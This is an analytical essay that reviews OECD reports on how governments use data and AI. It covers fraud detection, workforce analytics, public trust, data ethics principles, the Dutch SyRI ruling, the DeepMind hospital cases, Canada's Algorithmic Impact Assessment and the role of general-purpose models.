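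Governments find it easy to justify using data to detect error and fraud because the return is in money. The OECD describes models that the British tax authority uses to estimate who is likely to make errors or evade tax, based on past compliance, income and occupation. The model for value-added tax brought in an estimated GBP 200 million a year and doubled the revenue collected per caseworker. In a separate report, *Countering Fraud in Social Benefit Programmes*, the OECD argues for concentrating on the greatest risks and evaluating anti-fraud measures.

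By 2025, the OECD was discussing the same work in terms of artificial intelligence (AI). *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025) analyses 200 government uses of AI. In its chapter on integrity, the OECD advises public bodies to start with low-risk tasks, where mistakes do less harm, and to plan early for the computing and storage that a larger system would need. It also recommends that people keep the final authority over sensitive decisions and that evidence produced by AI come with an audit trail. The OECD calls a "unified and interoperable data foundation" essential, and most of the components it names, such as standard formats and data governance frameworks, are also in the 2019 model.

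The OECD's *AI in Government* web page gives examples of how governments use AI. Lithuania's Special Investigation Service developed a machine-learning tool that combines several data sources to help officers prioritise possible fraud involving EU funds. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has an assistant called ChatTCU that retrieves case information and interprets regulations for auditors. In Bogotá, a system called VigIA flags high-risk public contracts before any violation occurs. The OECD gives no results for these tools, so the examples show what governments are trying but little about how well the tools work. The British system for detecting inconsistencies in benefit claims does include random audits to stop staff relying too heavily on the software. Such audits could also find fraud that the software misses, which the evidence from Korea and New York doesn't cover.

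### Civil service staffing

The second annex, *Data-driven human resources management*, applies the framework to governments' own employees and reduces the three uses of data to two: forecasting and planning, and monitoring and evaluation. Most OECD member countries centrally collected basic data such as the number, age and gender of their staff. Fewer than half centrally collected data on performance, which is hard to measure consistently across jobs.

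For example, the Public Service Commission in New South Wales, Australia, wanted women to hold half of senior roles by 2025, and built a model that projected their share from current rates of recruitment and departure. It showed that women would have to receive six out of ten senior appointments, up from four at the time. By the time of the study, the rate had reached 5.5 out of ten. The model is little more than arithmetic, but it gave managers a number they could check each year to track progress toward the target.

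Predicting who will resign is more contentious. A British estimate put the cost of turnover to the civil service at GBP 36 million to GBP 74 million a year. Researchers who studied US federal employees found that resignations spiked at around 6.25 years of service, regardless of age. A manager could use such predictions to offer someone a raise or flexible hours before they decide to leave. The OECD report cites a warning that such data can suggest "dangerous and unfounded correlations" and lead managers to the wrong conclusions. If a model links gender to resignations, for instance, an unethical manager may discriminate against certain applicants. Employees may also answer staff surveys less honestly if they believe their answers will be used to predict whether they will resign.

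Even a well-founded link between gender and resignations would be an unfair reason not to hire someone. The research that the OECD reviews includes age, gender, ethnicity and marital status among its predictors, so better statistics would not remove the problem. The New South Wales model largely avoids it by projecting a share of the whole workforce rather than making predictions about individuals.

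Six years later, governments had barely tried the idea. In *AI in civil service reform*, another chapter of the 2025 report, the OECD calls the use of AI to predict resignations and plan workforces "extremely nascent" and says it found few concrete cases. Governments were experimenting with AI mainly in recruitment and training. For some junior jobs, the British tax authority used a tool that scores candidates' recorded answers to six questions. In a six-week Australian pilot that began in 2023, AI drafted an online course from documents staff supplied, and 60% to 70% of its output was usable. The drafting was very fast, but experts still had to review the material, which was already the usual bottleneck.

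The OECD found little rigorous evidence that any of these tools worked. It attributes this partly to poor data, since most administrations lack good information about their staff, the demands of specific jobs and individual performance. Their descriptive data often cover only age, sex, education and career path. A model that predicts resignations from those records would have to rely heavily on the characteristics that made the 2019 warning necessary.

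## Public trust, algorithms and artificial intelligence

A government that wants to use data needs people to give it accurate information and to accept what officials do with it. In *The role of data in building trust*, the report's fourth chapter, the OECD defines trust as a person's belief that another person or an institution will meet their expectations of good behaviour. It says that trust in institutions depends partly on competence, which includes responding to people's needs and dealing reliably with uncertainty, and partly on the values of integrity, openness and fairness.

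The OECD report offers little evidence that how governments handle data affects trust. It reports that only 38% of people had confidence in their national government in 2014–16, four percentage points less than in 2005–07, but it attributes the decline to events such as the 2008 financial crisis. A more relevant figure comes from the OECD's later *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which reports that 52% of people across 30 member countries trust their government to use their personal data for legitimate purposes. This suggests a real problem, but it doesn't show how much of it better data practices would solve.

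Defining trust as a belief also means that it can be mistaken. A government that secretly misuses data keeps the public's trust until somebody finds out. Most of the OECD's practical advice is really about deserving trust, which is a better goal. The advice covers four areas:

- ethics: officials should avoid harming anyone through their use of data, even when the law permits that use
- privacy and consent: people should know why a government wants their data and agree to provide them for that purpose
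- transparency: governments should explain their decisions and their use of data clearly and in good time
- security: governments should prevent unauthorised access to data and unauthorised use.

The OECD illustrates the difference between unethical and unlawful uses of data with an example from the Open Data Institute. Someone publishes the names and clinics of abortion providers in a place where abortion is considered unacceptable and women are likely to face violence. Even if this is legal, it is unethical because it may lead to harm. The example shows why officials should consider more than legality, but it doesn't show that ethics guidelines are the best remedy, since a legislature could ban such publication.

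On security, the OECD cites the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit organisations in over 150 countries, including Britain's National Health Service. A software update would have limited the damage. NotPetya, a month later, could also infect updated computers and caused an estimated USD 10 billion of damage. Connecting registers, as the OECD advises, makes security more important because a breach of a shared system can expose records from many public bodies.

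### Consent and the Portuguese discount

Portugal's automatic energy discount is hard to reconcile with the OECD's idea of informed consent. Households did not apply for it, so they had no form on which to agree to have their tax, social security and energy records matched. The OECD notes that Portuguese citizens can refuse to let public bodies share their data in certain cases, but does not say whether the discount was one of them.

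The lack of consent does not make the discount unlawful. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and public bodies usually rely on others, such as a task set by law. The OECD report wrongly says the GDPR bars companies from using anyone's data without that person's agreement. This mistake makes consent look like people's main protection, although they often can't realistically refuse to give data to a tax office.

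Other protections are more useful here, such as telling people about the matching and using the data only for that purpose. The OECD lists several rights that some governments grant, including the right to know which public bodies have used one's data and why. The list also includes the right to have to provide data to government only once and the right to refuse to let one public body pass one's data to another. These two rights conflict, because anyone who refuses will have to provide the same data again.

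Most households that received the discount presumably welcomed it, but to find them, the system probably also had to check the records of people who did not qualify. A government can use the same kind of matching to look for fraud, which far fewer people would welcome.

### From eight guidelines to ten principles

In June 2019, the E-Leaders thematic group on data, led by the Netherlands, agreed on eight ethical guidelines for public servants who handle data. The group kept working on them until the end of 2020, led jointly by the OECD and the Dutch interior ministry. The OECD published the result in 2021 as ten *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector*. Most of the eight guidelines closely match one of the principles.

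| Guideline, 2019 | Closest principle, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Serve public value | None, but a general consideration in the introduction |
| Be clear about the purpose of data use | Be specific about the purpose, especially with personal data |
| Define boundaries for use | Define boundaries for access, sharing and use |
| Use data with integrity | Manage data with integrity |
| Be accountable | Be accountable and proactive in managing risks |
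| Be understandable and transparent | Be clear, inclusive and open; publish open data and source code |
| Broaden citizens' control over personal data | Broaden the control of individuals and groups over their data |
| Avoid discrimination and support inclusion | Partly "be clear, inclusive and open"; otherwise a general consideration |
| No equivalent | Know and follow government-wide rules on data |
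| No equivalent | Build ethics into decision making |
| No equivalent | Keep control of the data used to train AI, and match automation to risk |

The additions are more practical than most of the original guidelines. For example, the OECD suggests that governments consider ethics when they approve and fund digital projects, and write ethical requirements into contracts with suppliers.

The 2019 chapter cites Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, who argued in 2018 that ethical frameworks need common criteria for judging whether anyone has applied them. Without such criteria, he warned, the frameworks risk becoming "arbitrary, optional or meaningless". The OECD adds that organisations may adopt ethics as a soft alternative to regulation.

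Some of the eight guidelines are open to Wagner's criticism. Under "Use data with integrity", officials should not abuse their position, but the guideline gives them no way to decide whether a borderline project passes. The guideline on accountability is better, because an outsider can check whether people have somewhere to report a mistake. The OECD did not try to make the others testable. In the report's *Conclusions*, it told governments to treat the guidelines as suggestions and adapt them, since "no two countries are the same". In May 2021, the OECD held a webinar that covered how to avoid "data ethics washing" (OECD, 2021).

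There is still a reasonable case for non-binding guidance. It can cover harmful uses of data that the law allows and everyday decisions that legislators will never consider. In *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report on AI in government, the OECD adds that shared guidance saves each team from interpreting the law alone, a task that can lead cautious officials to avoid new technology altogether. The OECD does not present guidance as a substitute for law. It acknowledged in 2021 that publishing principles does not guarantee that anyone will follow them, and in 2025 it advised governments to consider binding rules in important areas.

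### What the law added in the Dutch SyRI case

The Netherlands led work on the guidelines, and its SyRI system ("system risk indication") is a good example of their limits. SyRI linked records from several public bodies, on subjects such as work, taxes, benefits and debts, to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The authorities used it in selected neighbourhoods and did not disclose how the risk model worked.

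Civil society organisations sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, partly because nobody outside government could verify how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

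SyRI had a basis in Dutch law, so an official who checked only whether it was legal could have concluded that it was. Eight months before the ruling, the Dutch-led group had agreed on the guideline that governments should explain the role of algorithms. SyRI was hard to reconcile with that guideline, but nobody could use the guideline to stop it. Under the Convention, the claimants had a right they could invoke, the court had a standard it could apply, and the ruling bound the government. These legal protections are much closer to the criteria Wagner wanted.

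However, the ruling came about six years after the legislation took effect. Officials could have prevented the problem by taking the guidelines seriously at the design stage.

The governments behind SyRI and the Portuguese discount both linked people's records without asking for their consent. The systems differ mainly in how their errors affect people. A household that the Portuguese system misses does not get the discount, while someone whom SyRI wrongly flagged could face an investigation without knowing why.

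### The two DeepMind cases

The 2019 chapter also refers to two projects in which British hospitals shared patient data with DeepMind, Google's AI company. It doesn't make clear that they are separate. The first, with the Royal Free hospital trust in London, appears in a quotation from Wagner, who describes the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records to test an app for detecting acute kidney injury. The finding was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, not against DeepMind.

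The second case is a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital on AI for eye care. The OECD writes that Moorfields and DeepMind "were found to have committed major breaches of contract", including storing data in places their agreement did not mention and sharing data with third parties without clear consent. It does not say who found this and cites only a trade publication. The regulator's 2017 finding cannot support the claim, because it concerned a different hospital and project. Readers should treat the accusation against Moorfields as unconfirmed and use the Royal Free case instead, which also shows governments more clearly that a public body remains responsible for the data it gives to a company.

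### Algorithmic transparency and Canada's questionnaire

Algorithmic transparency means telling people when a government uses an algorithm in a decision, what data the algorithm uses and how it reaches its result. The OECD called for it in 2019 because it helps people find errors and biases and exercise their rights over their data. The OECD also described it as a powerful way to strengthen trust, but that depends on what people learn, since the details of a bad system should make them trust it less.

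Governments have been slow to make their algorithms transparent. In *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), the OECD reports that 21 of 36 member countries had committed to algorithmic transparency beyond the OECD AI Principles, but only 11 had a law or standard on it and only six had a public register of algorithms. These registers can also be very incomplete. The Dutch register contained only about 5% of the government's AI systems in October 2024, according to an audit cited by the OECD. It now lists over 1,300 algorithms, but nobody can tell how complete it is without a full inventory of the systems in use.

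Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment does more than require disclosure. A federal department must answer a questionnaire about the decision process, the data and the system's design before it introduces an automated decision system. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and a government directive sets safeguards for each level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also publish the assessment results.

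The 2019 report presented Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment mainly as an aid for designers, but the OECD now describes it as mandatory. Outsiders can check whether a department has completed and published one, so it avoids much of Wagner's criticism. Its weakness is that departments assess their own systems before using them. In the OECD's 2025 survey, Canada reported neither audits of AI systems after deployment nor internal review committees, either of which could catch mistakes in those assessments. Most countries do even less than Canada, since only 14 of 36 required any risk assessment before deployment.

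### Whether data must come before AI

In the report's *Introduction*, the OECD claims that a data-driven public sector "enables the effective use" of technologies such as AI. Its later publications make a stronger argument:

1. AI systems depend on the quality of their data.
2. Government data are often fragmented or poor.
3. Governments therefore need good data governance before they can use AI well.

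There is decent evidence that AI depends on data. *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, another chapter of the 2025 report, cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that data problems were among the main causes of failed AI projects. But good data are not enough, because RAND also blamed poor understanding of the problem and the use of AI where it was unnecessary, and the OECD found that a lack of skills was the most common obstacle in government.

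The OECD found data problems in nearly every area of government it studied. Some records exist only on paper, as is common in courts, and others are incomplete or inconsistent. Public bodies often can't share the data they do have because the rules are unclear or approval takes months. The OECD traces most of these problems to inadequate data governance. In its 2025 survey, only 18 of 36 countries had data governance frameworks to support AI.

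The conclusion is harder to defend. All 18 countries with such a framework used AI in central government, but so did 17 of the 18 without one. Governments can evidently start using AI without a framework. Having one may help them use AI more widely. Of the seven countries that used AI in all four areas the OECD measured, five had a framework, compared with 13 of the other 29. But Latvia and Luxembourg used AI in all four areas without one, and a well-run administration may be better at both governance and AI.

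The OECD argues that without strong data governance, AI will mostly remain in small pilots. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public sector AI projects, 58% were still planned, in development or at the pilot stage. But in a similar database for Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% were in operation, although that database relies on public information, which probably favours finished projects. Pilots can also stall because nobody knows whether they worked. Only ten of 36 countries had measured the impact of any government use of AI.

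The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that a government should make sure the data behind a particular system are good enough before relying on it, but does not have to repair all its data first. The OECD gives similar practical advice. It suggests starting with low-risk tasks and with internal or open data, and cites Finland's shared services centre for finance and staffing, which began with simple automation and later moved towards machine learning.

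### General-purpose models

The argument that data must come first applies best when a public body trains a model on its own records. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, come already trained, mostly on data from outside government, so a ministry with poor registers can still use one to improve a letter. They can also extract information from badly organised documents, which makes some data problems easier to fix. The OECD found that 64% of member countries used generative AI in government by the end of 2024. The most common use, in 20 of 36 countries, was to help staff with tasks such as drafting and finding information.

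Government records still matter when the answer depends on facts about a particular person, company or case. A general-purpose model can explain the rules for a benefit, but it can't determine whether someone qualifies without access to their current records. It also can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, or give one public body legal permission to see another's files. Many government uses of AI depend on such facts. In *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD found that 45% of the cases it analysed supported decisions or forecasts, and 30% aimed to improve accountability or detect anomalies.

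General-purpose models therefore weaken the argument for tasks such as drafting, but much less for decisions about individuals. For such decisions, the data a model consults while working become more important than the data used to train it. Errors may also be harder to notice, because when a model puts a wrong date from a register into a fluent paragraph, it looks as convincing as a correct one. Governments must also control what staff enter into these tools, but only 13 of 36 countries had data standards or protocols for this.

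### Testing and human oversight

In 2019 the OECD advised governments to look for bias in their data and to consider how they might audit automated decisions. It also reproduced British principles that call for monitoring and evaluation, and Canadian ones that let people challenge decisions made with AI. A model can be inaccurate even when its records are accurate, but neither the chapter on trust nor the conclusions include advice to test a model's accuracy before using it or to compare its error rates for different groups. The eight guidelines refer to people's rights over automated decisions, but do not specify which decisions an official should make or review.

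The 2021 principles partly fill this gap. The OECD advised officials to assess AI systems for risks, match human oversight to the level of risk and give people a formal way to challenge the results. It also said that decisions requiring insight into someone's circumstances, such as eligibility for public services, should not rely solely on automation. Taken literally, this would rule out a fully automatic version of Portugal's energy discount. The principle does not distinguish between granting and refusing a benefit. It would make more sense to let a system grant a benefit automatically but require an official to review any refusal.
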